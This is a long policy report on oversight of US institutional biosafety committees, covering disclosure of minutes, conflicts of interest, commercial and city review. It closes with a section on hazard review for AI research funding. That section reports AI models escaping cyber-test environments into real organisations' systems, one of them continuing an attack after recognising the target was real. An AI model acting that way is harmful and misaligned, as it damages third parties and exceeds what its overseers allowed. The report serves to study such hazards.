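The Sunshine Project tried a more ambitious test in 2006. According to its *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006), the group set out to survey 444 registered committees, and 436 had received its letter by 20 March. This time it asked for three years of minutes and warned that it would complain to NIH about any committee that did not reply.

Hammond (2007) reported the results to a House of Representatives subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*. From the replies, the group selected 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above, leaving out those that seemed to use BSL-3 only for HIV. It then searched three public databases for federal grants to these institutions for work that appeared to need BSL-3, and checked the minutes for a review of each grant.

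| What the minutes showed | Institutions (out of 100) | Share of the 68 with relevant grants |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every relevant grant | 2 | 3% |
| Review of at least half, but not all | 11 | 16% |
| Review of some, but less than half | 28 | 41% |
| Review of none | 27 | 40% |
| No relevant federal grants found | 32 | – |

Hammond told Congress that he could fully match grants to reviews at only 2 per cent of the institutions. Excluding the 32 institutions where there was nothing to match raises the figure only to 3 per cent. The sample may make the system look better than it is, since it includes only committees that answered the letter.

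The exercise is good evidence that the public could not verify most reviews, but a missing match does not prove that a committee failed to review the work. Only 27 per cent of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, and only 12 per cent described the hosts and vectors. If a university's minutes record only the approval of "protocol 05-112", nobody can connect that entry with a grant for plague research. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, so they would not have reviewed a grant to study an unmodified pathogen, and the NIH Guidelines did not require them to. A committee might also have approved a long-running project before the three years that the request covered. The group also had to guess from public descriptions which grants needed BSL-3.

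Some committees certainly failed to meet or to review research. After Hammond complained about the Institute for Genomic Research, later part of the Venter Institute, NIH asked whether its committee was reviewing research. The institute replied in December 2004 that it had found nine projects that the committee had not properly registered or reviewed. According to Hammond's testimony, the committee at AlphaVax, a company with about $42 million in NIH grants, had not met since May 2003, yet the company wrote in a July 2006 memorandum that the committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment. The University of Georgia's committee apparently held its first meeting in March 2006, a few days after the Sunshine Project asked again for its minutes.

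Hammond had reason to present the committees at their worst. He accepted that the United States needed a biodefence programme, but his first recommendation to Congress was to reduce the number of laboratories and people handling potential weapons agents, and he also wanted a moratorium on building new laboratories. His named examples are not a representative sample, but several rest on the institutions' own letters and minutes, which makes them harder to dismiss than his overall judgement. He also testified that he developed the tables with Margaret Race, so her 2008 criticism of the system was not fully independent of his.

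### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

Minutes mostly record what a committee was told. Uncovering an accident that a laboratory has kept to itself is a harder test of public access. Hammond's testimony describes a case where public access did this. His account warrants some caution because he was recounting his own success, but the main events involved inspections and orders by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Congress could check.

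In February 2006, researchers at Texas A&M University ran experiments with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a feverish illness, in a chamber that produces aerosols. One of them became infected. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university was legally required to report the infection, but it did not. The infected researcher also lacked the federal permission needed to handle the bacterium. In a routine inspection later that year, CDC noticed neither problem.

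Hammond asked for the university's accident records under the Texas Public Information Act. The university first sent a single page. After several months of letters and the involvement of the district attorney who enforces the act locally, it had released about 3,000 pages, including evidence of several unreported exposures to Q fever, another select agent. CDC returned in April and July 2007, issued cease-and-desist orders, and found further unreported exposures and irregularities in the university's accounts of its stocks.

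The case shows that records requests can reveal accidents that federal inspectors have missed. It is weaker evidence that the NIH rule on minutes would do the same. Hammond succeeded because Texas A&M is a public university, subject to a state law that covers accident records and that a prosecutor can enforce. A private university might have had to provide only its committee's minutes, which would not necessarily have mentioned the infection. If it had refused, Hammond could have complained to NIH, which by his count had already received about 150 complaints from his group without much effect.

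Other institutions may have started reporting more after the story broke. Two Texas universities with select agent programmes sent Hammond accident reports that all dated from after the story, and said they had no earlier records of any incident. He thought that either they had begun to report accidents or they were still withholding older records. Two other Texas institutions with BSL-3 laboratories said they had no record of even a possible exposure to a risk group 2 agent in seven years. Hammond found such answers hard to believe, because risk group 2 includes many common and fairly mild pathogens.

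Ordinary minutes are better for finding a committee's own mistakes. Hammond found from the University of Wisconsin's records that researchers had worked at BSL-3 in 2005 and 2006 with DNA copies of the entire Ebola virus genome. The Guidelines required BSL-4, because the copies could still have produced live virus. The committee had reviewed and approved the work, and NIH had funded it without noticing the error. An outsider could find the error only because the university's minutes were detailed. Hammond acknowledged that the same was true of most of the accidents he listed, so his list was skewed towards more open institutions.

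### Eight New York institutions

Undark repeated the test on a small scale in October 2021. It asked eight institutions in and around New York City for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks and several reminders later, none had sent minutes. An email to the Albert Einstein College of Medicine committee's public contact address bounced because the address accepted messages only from approved senders or people inside the institution. SUNY Downstate never replied.

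Four institutions eventually sent minutes and invitations: Columbia University, New York Medical College, NYU Langone Health and Rockefeller University. A fifth, Weill Cornell Medicine, said its minutes were ready to post after nearly five months. Columbia at first declined to let the reporter attend. NYU Langone made him travel to a conference room in Manhattan to watch its entirely virtual meeting with a press officer, a biosafety administrator and a member of the legal office. The university said it would ask the same of any member of the public.

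Eight institutions in one city cannot represent the whole country, and some universities elsewhere, including Vanderbilt and Georgia State, answered Undark more quickly. Boston University was already posting all its minutes voluntarily. But the eight were large research centres, and the journalist who made the request knew the rule and kept asking, whereas a local resident with a passing worry would probably have given up.

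Two institutions also showed signs of improvement. Rockefeller had resisted Hammond's requests in 2004 and, by his account, ignored them in 2006, but it sent Undark minutes and an invitation to a meeting. New York Medical College (2021) adopted a written procedure for public requests on 16 December 2021, about two months after Undark wrote to it. The timing may be a coincidence, but the college had already been subject to requests for minutes for years, and the procedure did not replace any earlier policy.

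### Minutes online since June 2025

Until 2025, people who wanted to see a committee's minutes had to request them from its institution. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, pointed out that getting a current picture of the system would have meant writing to hundreds of institutions every few months. In February 2025 Hammond was still filing complaints, this time alleging that the University of Southern California had not answered requests for minutes while it planned aerosol experiments with H5N1 influenza.

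An NIH notice of 28 March 2025 on "Promoting Maximal Transparency", described on the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page, requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on a public website, without waiting for a request. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* says institutions must post the minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and staff have made any permitted redactions, and must keep them online for at least five years. Minutes of earlier meetings remain available on request.

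NIH also no longer lets institutions redact information that is widely available elsewhere, such as the names of committee members and principal investigators, grant numbers and the agents in use. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) makes clear that the rule covers select agents. NIH publishes each committee's full membership list on its registration website, so people no longer need to ask the institution for it.

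The template is optional, but institutions that use another format should cover the same points. For each project, the minutes should give a short description, the section of the Guidelines that applies, the risks and precautions, the biosafety level and the vote. They should also record any incidents and inspection reports the committee considered. If institutions follow this advice, anyone could repeat Hammond's comparison of grants and minutes without sending a letter, and far fewer reviews would be untraceable.

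Compliance is harder to judge because nobody appears to have published a count of how many institutions have complied. Many of the 2026 minutes that show how committees reach their decisions are online because of this rule. Columbia, which had hesitated to admit a reporter in 2021, posted *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) for its April meeting, including the names of the five members who were absent. But a search for posted minutes finds only the institutions that post them, and the rest appear only on NIH's register. A researcher could check the website of every institution with a registered committee in a few weeks, which was not possible when minutes were available only on request.

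The minutes also vary in detail. NIH expects them to include the reasons for particular decisions, yet its own committee in Montana recorded no reason for keeping the SARS-CoV-2 project at BSL-3. The rule sets no deadline for approving minutes. Committees normally approve them at their next meeting, and the Guidelines do not set how often committees must meet, so the public might wait many months to read about a decision at a small institution.

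Open meetings remain optional, and there may be little demand for them. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) for July record that nobody from the public had asked to attend, and its November minutes record the same. Both meetings were online, so attending would have taken little effort. Most people probably do not know that the committee exists. The likely readers of posted minutes are journalists and campaigners such as U.S. Right to Know, which already publishes minutes it obtained through records requests.

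The 2026 draft policy would go further by requiring institutions to use templates and post their incident reports online. At present, people who want an incident report usually have to request it from NIH or check whether the minutes mention the incident. Pearson (2007), testifying to Congress on the same day as Hammond, asked for a "universally mandatory and transparent" system for reporting incidents. The draft would meet only part of that request, because it would apply only to institutions with NIH funding and would keep reports of near misses confidential.

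The draft's proposal to let a single member approve lower-risk projects could also make the minutes less useful. NIH does not currently let committees approve projects by email, because there would be no meeting for the public to attend and no proper minutes. Single-member approval could leave a similar gap. If the full committee had nothing to discuss when it heard of these approvals, the minutes might contain little more than a list. NIH could avoid this by requiring the approving member to write down the reasons and post them with the minutes.

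### The case against openness

Biosafety professionals who object to fuller disclosure usually raise security first. Minutes can show where a dangerous pathogen is and who works with it, which might help a thief. Hammond replied that he had filed more than 1,000 requests for such records and that institutions could easily solve this by blacking out room numbers and details of security systems. NIH's template similarly includes an institution's general location, so that residents know what is happening nearby, but not the laboratory's address.

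The names of the pathogens are more contentious. In *Scientific Openness and National Security After 9-11*, Harris and Steinbruner (2005) note that even the US Army treated the identity of the organisms in its biodefence research as unclassified. They argue that secrecy about biodefence can damage security by making it harder for Congress to supervise the work and leading other countries to suspect a weapons programme. They were writing about biodefence research in general rather than committee minutes, and they favoured restricting some especially sensitive findings. But minutes rarely need to include such findings, because committee members usually review an experiment before anyone has done it.

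Redaction also protects most trade secrets. GAO's survey gives some reason to think the risk is small, since 92 per cent of chairs did not believe that unaffiliated members threatened proprietary information. But institutions had chosen those members, and a company may worry more about competitors reading its minutes. In November 2006, Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused his requests. By the following September, eight had provided at least some minutes, while 17 had withdrawn from NIH's register or become inactive without providing any. Companies that take no NIH money can withdraw at any time, so stricter disclosure rules may lead fewer companies to accept any oversight.

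Harassment is a harder problem because redaction does much less to prevent it. Virologists received threats during the Covid-19 pandemic, and some researchers fear that activists will single them out. Rebecca Moritz, then biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she was "all for transparency" as long as it did not put intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety at risk. Under the 2025 rule, institutions can withhold members' home addresses and telephone numbers but not their names, which NIH says are already public. That reasoning is fair for a scientist who publishes papers and holds federal grants, but weaker for a local resident who volunteers on the committee, whose name is public mainly because NIH has put it online. In 2004 the Medical College of Georgia left protocols out of its minutes to protect its researchers, and later used numbers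 in place of names. Using numbers would have let the public follow the decisions without identifying the people, but NIH's current guidance does not allow it.

Sam Lipson, who chaired the city biosafety committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thinks openness can calm people. After people left flyers on cars near MIT that wrongly warned of bioweapons research, he met two of those responsible, explained how the city regulated laboratories and invited them to join a committee. They declined, and he never heard from them again. Openness may reassure worried neighbours who want information, but it is less likely to work with someone across the country who has already decided that a scientist is a criminal.

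Committees may also write less down when the public can read their minutes. Hammond found in 2007 that the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center put any substantive account of its reviews in annexes, so the minutes showed little more than who had attended. He could not tell whether universities that did this were avoiding disclosure or hiding a committee that did very little. Members who know their words will be online might raise their doubts with the investigator privately before the meeting, which could improve the protocol but would leave the public with a record of easy unanimous votes.

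Redaction cannot solve that problem, since it only removes what somebody has written. NIH can best protect against it by insisting that minutes give the reasons for each decision, while still letting committees leave out who said what. It would also have to read some of the minutes. Because committees post them online, NIH staff could easily check a sample and question committees whose minutes contain no risk assessment or show no meetings for a year. The 2025 guidance does not commit NIH to doing so.

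## Conflicts of interest and the attempts to limit them

Posted minutes show who sat on a committee and how it voted, but not whether the members were impartial. A member may have a stake in the project or work alongside the scientist who proposed it. The institution earns money from the research its committee reviews, and NIH, which oversees the committees, exists to promote that research. The Guidelines deal with a member's own stake through recusal. For the other conflicts, people have tried or proposed unaffiliated members, hired committees, city regulators and a new federal agency.

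### Members with a stake in the project

Under the current Guidelines, members may not help to review or approve a project if they work on it, expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it, though they may still answer the committee's questions. Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest for Members of the IBC* (2011) repeats this rule and tells members to report conflicts to the chair. North Dakota State University's *Conflict of Interest IBC Members* (2011) extends it to alternates, consultants and guests, and specifies that conflicted members must withdraw from both the discussion and the vote.

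NIH's 2026 draft policy would add "any other conflict of interest" to the grounds for recusal, but it does not define the phrase. The phrase could cover a spouse, a close collaborator or a rival for the same grant, and committees would probably interpret it differently.

The draft would also let a committee count recused members towards its quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. NIH does not currently set a quorum, and many committees use a simple majority of voting members. If a five-member committee needs three people present, and two of the three who attend work on the project under review, the third could apparently approve it alone. The provision would help small colleges, where the few people who understand a technique are often the ones using it, and their recusals could otherwise stop the committee from reviewing their work. NIH could keep the provision and still require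 a minimum number of votes from members without a conflict.

Recusal also depends on members admitting their conflicts. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do so on biosafety committees. For the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects, *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* cites a survey of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions. In the previous year, 36 per cent had at least one relationship with industry, and they had told their boards about only two-thirds of these relationships. Nearly a third of those who reported conflicts had taken part in the reviews anyway.

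Biosafety committees may have fewer commercial conflicts, because much of what they review is laboratory research that involves no company. But they rely on the same self-reporting. Since 2025, institutions have had to leave the names of members and investigators unredacted in their minutes, so outsiders can check whether scientists voted on their own projects. The minutes would not reveal a member's shares in a company or planned collaborations.

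### Colleagues judging colleagues

If everyone who knew the investigator had to withdraw, many university committees would have hardly any members left. Zach Adelman was seeking tenure when he became chair of Virginia Tech's committee. Tenure depends on the approval of more senior academics, and as chair he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. He told Undark that these conversations could become confrontational. The recusal rule did not address this conflict because he had no stake in the projects.

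Adelman is now a professor at Texas A&M University. His account shows that a junior chair can resist the pressure, but not how many do. A chair who had approved a senior colleague's protocol without proper scrutiny would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

NIH's summary of its December 2001 conference, *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, warned that untenured academics might be biased when reviewing their seniors. Some participants proposed that committee members from the institution should never vote. But a committee needs to know how skilled the investigator is and what the laboratory is like, and colleagues know this best. If only outsiders voted, they would still depend on insiders for much of their information. The summary concluded that a well-constituted committee could balance familiarity with independence, but it did not explain how.

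Recusal can remove the members a committee most needs. *Members of the Same Club*, a study of conflicts on human-subjects review boards, describes a trainee doctor who told his own department's faculty what was wrong with their protocols. The board told him he could recuse himself because the department might resent his criticism, but he kept reviewing. Recusal would have made him safer, but the board would have lost a reviewer who was willing to criticize the protocols.

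Committees can send protocols to specialists elsewhere, as Adelman sometimes did. This removes the pressure of a shared workplace, but outside experts may compete with the scientists they review, as *Ethical Review of Animal Research and the Standards of Procedural Justice* points out about animal ethics committees in Europe. A simpler precaution would be to appoint chairs who have tenure. They would still have to work with the people they criticised, but those people would have less power over their careers.

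### Unaffiliated members

The unaffiliated members, who fill at least two seats on every committee, do not depend on the institution for promotion. GAO examined the committees' membership in 1987 and found that most unaffiliated members had backgrounds in genetic engineering, the background that chairs valued least for these seats. Chairs most wanted someone from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had one.

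Even so, about 70 per cent of chairs said unaffiliated members promoted impartial review of colleagues' proposals, and 76 per cent said they would keep them if NIH dropped the requirement.

| Statement about unaffiliated members | Public-sector chairs who agreed | Company chairs who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
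| They suggest worthwhile improvements to the review procedures | 67% | 81% |
| They sometimes raise scientific issues that others would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |
| It is difficult to find replacements for them | 58% | 64% |

These are the opinions of chairs, who had reason to speak well of their own committees. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so some public-sector chairs must have agreed both that outsiders promoted impartiality and that they contributed very little. They may have thought that colleagues were more careful when an outsider was present, even one who said little. Many committees also made it hard for lay members to contribute. Only 26 per cent of public-sector chairs and 36 per cent of company chairs said investigators had to write their submissions in terms non-technical members could understand.

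No later survey appears to have repeated these questions. In 2022 Undark reported that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Companies that run committees had invited David Gillum to serve as a community member, although he was the chief safety officer at Arizona State University and a former president of ABSA International.

Outside members with a technical background can still be useful. At the Columbia University meeting that Undark attended, a community member with experience of clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep the two from mingling. A lay member might not have thought of that. But scientists from elsewhere may share the assumptions of the scientists they review. Terry Kwan, a community member of two committees in the Boston area, told NIH's 2001 conference that lay people challenged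 those assumptions and forced researchers to use plain language. She suggested recruiting science teachers and the leaders of non-profit organisations. Other participants thought a local resident would be more likely to ask whether the fire department knew how to handle an emergency. With two seats for outsiders, a committee can include one member with a technical background and one without.

However, two votes count for little on a large committee. There seem to be no recent national figures for biosafety committees, but *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (2012) examined animal care committees at 21 institutions with large amounts of NIH funding. The committees averaged 23 members, of whom just under 10 per cent were unaffiliated and about two-thirds were animal researchers. A biosafety committee of that size could meet NIH's minimum with two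 outsiders, a similar proportion. They would have to influence decisions through their questions, which they can only do if they attend. NIH recommends, but does not require, that at least one attend every meeting. All three local members of NIH's own committee in Montana missed the January 2026 meeting at which it approved the coronavirus project. The draft policy keeps the two seats but does not require either member to attend.

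Biosafety professionals want more freedom to choose these members. ABSA International told NIH in March 2026 that NIH's limits on how far away members may live, and on perceived conflicts of interest, left fewer eligible and willing candidates. It asked NIH to support local control of the appointments. Local control would probably make seats easier to fill, but it would also give the institution more say over who counts as independent of it.

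### The institution's interest in its own grants

An institution still has a conflict of interest when its committee includes unaffiliated members, because it appoints those members, employs the biosafety staff and receives the grant money. If the committee delays a project, the institution may lose income or a prominent scientist. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, told Undark that the system "has inherent, built-in conflict of interest" because it gives full responsibility for reviewing research to the institution that will carry it out. He considers lax oversight the expected result.

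Barbara Johnson, the biosafety consultant, argues instead that self-interest gives an institution a reason to want a strong committee. A weak one could, for example, allow an employee to be infected, which could lead to a lawsuit, a closed laboratory and bad publicity.

Her argument works best for accidents that quickly harm the institution, and less well for an outbreak that mostly harms people elsewhere, especially if nobody can trace it to a laboratory. It also depends on administrators noticing weaknesses before something goes wrong. In 2004, Edward Hammond requested committees' minutes and found that several had rarely or never met in person. He also recalled to Undark that Utah State, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. Other universities admitted similar failings in writing. If self-interest were enough, their administrators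 should have corrected such basic faults before an activist asked about them.

Johnson has met few weak programmes, but a consultant may mostly meet institutions that care enough to pay for advice. Ebright had served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and said it functioned well, which complicates his own case. The conflict evidently does not ruin every committee, and much may depend on whether senior administrators back the people who raise concerns. The 2026 white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* says implementation is uneven and depends heavily on each institution's resources and expertise.

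A little evidence suggests that many administrators are not very interested. One respondent to ABSA International's survey observed that, with very few exceptions, biosafety professionals in the discussions of NIH's reforms had spoken for themselves and not for their institutions, and blamed a lack of engagement by institutional leaders. Another explanation is that universities are slow to approve official statements.

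A few institutions have given up some control voluntarily. Vical, a biotechnology company, told NIH's 2001 conference that outsiders outnumbered employees on its committee and that no managers sat on it. Another respondent to the ABSA International survey wanted an external regulator to have to agree that a facility was safe before work could resume, if a biosafety officer had found a serious gap there. This would protect an officer whose employer wanted to reopen quickly, but it could also keep a laboratory closed while it waited for an inspector. The draft policy makes NIH responsible for verifying that an institution has responded properly to a reported incident, but it does not require a laboratory to stay closed until NIH has done so.

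### Commercial committees

An institution can also hire a company to run its committee. At NIH's 2001 conference, the University of Florida said it used a commercial committee for company-funded trials and its own committee for NIH-funded ones. Western Institutional Review Board, which had long sold reviews of research on human subjects, presented its new biosafety service there. The same core experts served on the committees of many sites, and each site added at least two local members. Western argued that this reduced conflicts of interest because most members had no tie to the institution.

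NIH accepts such arrangements on several conditions, which NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* sets out:

- the research site, and not the company, must register the committee with NIH;
- at least two unaffiliated members must represent the community around the site, and they must be local if the company is far away;
- the committee must show that it knows the site's staff training, laboratory conditions and procedures;
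- someone at the site must have the authority to carry out the committee's instructions.

In practice, the company supplies the experts and administration, and the site supplies local knowledge. At Sabai, a contact at the site carries out the committee's directives but does not vote, according to the company's *Site Contact Responsibilities* (2026). WCG, another provider, requires at least one local community member for a quorum, which is stricter than NIH's rule. Its committees decide by majority vote, and it encourages the investigator to attend.

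Undark's 2022 investigation describes the business in the most detail. Advarra, one of the companies, had a core group of experts who each served on hundreds of committees. It could call on potential community members in every major American city at short notice, and it aimed to review a proposal within six business days. Clinical Biosafety Services started in February 2017 with one client and had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees less than five years later. Clients paid around $6,000 a year, and members received about $150 a meeting.

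The industry has probably grown since, although newer data on fees and review times are hard to find. On a page written in 2024 or later, WCG says it runs committees for more than 800 institutions in the United States and abroad. Three companies together had more than 1,000 committees in 2022, but that figure is not quite comparable because it counts committees rather than institutions.

Part of the demand comes from the way NIH divides up the work. Kavanagh (2021), in *Biosafety Oversight*, explains that since NIH withdrew its national panel from gene-transfer reviews, the committee at every trial site has had to assess the product as well as the site. The product's risks should hardly vary from one clinic to the next, so a company whose experts sit on all the committees can work much faster than dozens of separate committees. Kavanagh is a scientist at WCG, and his proposal to require committee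 review of every gene-transfer trial, regardless of funding, would bring companies like his more customers. But he also wants federal experts to assess whole classes of product centrally, which could reduce the companies' work, so it would be unfair to treat his argument as a sales pitch.

#### Whether paid reviewers favour their clients

Critics argue that a review company known for refusing projects would lose business. Daniel Eisenman, who ran Advarra's biosafety services, replied that the committee's decision did not affect anyone's pay, and that rubber-stamping projects would damage the company's reputation and the value of its reviews.

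Eisenman's first point is reasonable for individual members, since someone who earns $150 however they vote has little reason to favour a client. But it doesn't apply to the company, which wants the client to renew its contract and bring its next trial. The argument about reputation depends on whether clients can tell a careful review from a careless one and want the careful one. A client can easily see how long a review took and what it cost, but may not learn that the review was poor unless there is an accident, which is unlikely in most trials.

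University committees are not a neutral standard either. They rarely refused proposals in GAO's 1987 survey, so a high approval rate at a commercial committee would prove very little. A commercial reviewer may also find it easier to criticise a senior scientist than the scientist's junior colleague would. Commercial review replaces the pressure of a shared workplace with the pressure to keep a customer, and nobody appears to have shown which affects reviews more.

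Researchers could now test whether commercial committees are less demanding than university committees. In a trial with many sites, both kinds may review the same product under the same protocol. Since June 2025 the sites covered by the Guidelines have had to post their minutes, so a researcher could compare the biosafety levels, the conditions each committee imposed and the questions it recorded. If commercial committees consistently asked for less at similar sites, that would support the critics. The researcher would have to allow for differences in facilities, and for companies that wrote fuller minutes.

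Gillum told Undark he doubted that the commercial committees truly represented the institution and the community, although he believed they met NIH's requirements. Local knowledge seems to be the model's weaker side. An expert who sits on hundreds of committees cannot know each clinic well, and a community member recruited at short notice may not either. This probably matters less at a clinic using a well-understood product than at a university laboratory working with unfamiliar pathogens.

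NIH wants people to know when a company is involved. Under the draft policy, an institution would have to disclose an externally administered committee in its written assurance. NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) specifies that minutes must be posted on the website of the institution doing the research, not the company's. Neither measure changes the company's incentive to please its client, but both make the reviews easier to check. The draft policy would also remove some gene-transfer trials from committee review, which could shrink the companies' market.

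### NIH as funder and overseer

Hiring a company does not change who oversees the committee. NIH defends its position by arguing that funding research responsibly includes overseeing it, and that its knowledge of the science makes it good at the job. Its relationship with the committees supports part of this argument. Jessica Tucker told Undark that her office received thousands of emailed questions a year, which usually started its discussions with committees about their difficulties. Committees might ask less freely if the answers came from an agency whose main job was to penalize them.

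NIH has expertise, but it also has an interest in its grantees' success, and it runs laboratories itself. At Rocky Mountain Laboratories it pays for the research, employs the scientists, appoints the biosafety committee and writes the rules. Gillum said many people in the biosafety community would agree that if NIH was conducting the research, "maybe they shouldn't be self-policing". Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director when the Guidelines appeared, recalled at the 2001 conference that the agency had not wanted to regulate recombinant DNA research.

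Ebright wants Congress to replace the Guidelines with laws or regulations enforced by an independent federal agency. The failed Kennedy bill of 1977 would have done something similar. Hammond also wants oversight to be mandatory, with consequences for institutions that get it wrong. An agency that awards no grants would have less reason to overlook a grantee's failings, and under a statute it could regulate private laboratories that NIH cannot.

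Independence would not solve every problem. If the new agency kept the local committees, colleagues would still be judging colleagues. Most of the experts it would need work, or have worked, at the institutions it would inspect. The select agent programme already has a legal mandate, yet CDC inspectors overlooked the *Brucella* infection at Texas A&M. CDC also runs its own pathogen laboratories, so even that programme does not fully separate research from oversight.

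The case for an independent agency is therefore strongest for inspection and enforcement, where NIH has done least and its interest in the grantee matters most. NIH could continue to advise committees and classify new agents, where its scientific knowledge is most useful. This division would cost money and might create two sets of instructions, but it would address NIH's argument about expertise without leaving NIH to police its own grantees.

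Ebright told Undark in 2022 that members of Congress, virtually all Republicans, had asked him for advice. He predicted proposals for stricter oversight if control of Congress changed that year. NIH's draft, published four years later, leaves the agency in charge of both funding and compliance. Only the new national data centre would be separate, and it would have no enforcement power.

### City review in Boston and Cambridge

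Boston and Cambridge have independent biosafety committees that can examine proposed research and policies. Their reviewers belong to neither the institution nor its funder. Boston has greater powers over the most dangerous research. Laboratories there need the city committee's approval for BSL-3 and BSL-4 research, and the City Council has 30 days to review the highest-risk proposals and raise concerns. As of 2022, the Council had never used that power.

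Boston's rules grew out of a long dispute over Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories. The project received its first grant in 2003, and many residents objected to a high-security laboratory in the city. In response, the university promised full transparency and began posting its committee's minutes, years before NIH required it.

Kate Mellouk of Boston University told Undark that city review could slow research and that the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. The commission said it was working to streamline approvals. Neither gave an average delay, and there does not seem to be a public estimate of what the system costs the cities or the laboratories. A delay of a few weeks may matter much more to a team studying a new outbreak than to a five-year project.

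The effect on safety is just as uncertain. Mellouk and the commission disagree about it, and each had a part in the system they were judging. Comparing accident rates would not settle the disagreement, because serious accidents are rare and the two cities have few of the most dangerous laboratories. City officials also have interests of their own. Biotechnology brings jobs and tax revenue, which can make officials too lenient, but frightened voters can also push them to refuse safe work. The City Council's restraint gives some reassurance that safe work will not be refused.

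Other benefits are easier to see. Cambridge inspects laboratories, which NIH does not do routinely. It also offers free training to residents preparing to join a biosafety committee, which could help with the shortage of lay members who feel able to question scientists. The city could do both without a veto over research.

City review has limits even where it works well. The Boston Public Health Commission reportedly approved Boston University's work on a chimeric coronavirus, but this did not prevent a dispute over federal review. The model may also be hard to copy. Boston and Cambridge have many laboratories, many local experts and residents who have argued about this kind of research since the 1970s. A small town with one university would have to find qualified reviewers who did not work at the university, and it might do better to share a regional committee with its neighbours.

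## Hazard review as a condition of AI research funding so far

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, secure and under human control. Much of it is harmless, but some projects could hurt people outside the research. A test can reach real computer systems, a publication can help people misuse AI, and a safety technique can make AI systems more capable. A few funders of AI research have asked applicants to deal with such hazards before they receive money. The fullest example is at Stanford University.

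### What can go wrong in AI safety research

To test whether an AI model can break into computers, developers give it a simulated network to attack, usually with no internet connection. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems in six of those runs.

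The incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The machines had internet access, but Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had none. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, code from a model ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it had made contact with by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything.

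The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. The newest of the three models stopped at that point. Anthropic considers this consistent with better behaviour in more advanced models, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to be confident.

Anthropic also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It has an interest in that reading, and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The remedies matter more to a hazard reviewer than this distinction. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs as the tests ran. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems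 were in scope might have kept the models off the internet. A reviewer could ask about all of these in advance. Failures were rare, at about one run in 23,500, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some.

Publication creates a different problem, similar to the one in dual-use biology. If a team finds a way around the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack, developers need the details to repair the safeguards, but criminals could use the same details in the meantime. If the method works on a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot repair the copies people already have. Datasets raise the same problem, because people could use a collection of dangerous questions and correct answers to test a model's knowledge or to add to it.

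The effect on capabilities is harder to judge than whether a test environment is connected to the internet, which anyone with access to the environment can check. A technique that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably may make it safer, but may also make it more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. Some researchers would argue that developers would soon have found the technique anyway, and that withholding it would only leave their systems less safe. Whether they are right depends on what other laboratories are doing, which a reviewer cannot learn from one team's proposal.

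### Why human-subjects review misses most of these hazards

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain why institutional review boards review little AI research. Federal rules require their review only for projects that study human subjects. A project that studies an algorithm usually doesn't need review, even if the algorithm could later affect millions of people.

Even when the boards do review a project, their task is narrow. Under federal rules, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team paid volunteers to argue with a chatbot and measured how often they changed their minds, a board would check that the volunteers had consented and that the team protected their data, but would not consider whether a political campaign could use the results to manipulate voters. Anthropic's tests had no volunteers, so a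 board would have had no participants to protect.

Biosafety committees do not fill this gap, and neither does the federal policy of July 2026, which does not cover most purely computational biology. Some companies have voluntarily gone further. Microsoft Research set up an ethics programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as individual participants, but Bernstein and colleagues call this approach rare.

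### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and several Stanford colleagues created the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover what the review boards left out. They persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which funds researchers at the university, to withhold each grant until a panel had considered the project's risks to society. They tied the review to funding because most AI researchers at Stanford never needed a review board's approval, but many needed grants. A voluntary service would have attracted mainly researchers who already cared about ethics.

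Applicants had to write a two-part statement of at least one page. The first part described the project's main risks to the society it was aimed at, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. The second set out principles that researchers in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how the project's design applied them. Applicants were asked to consider what might happen if someone else built on the work or a company copied it.

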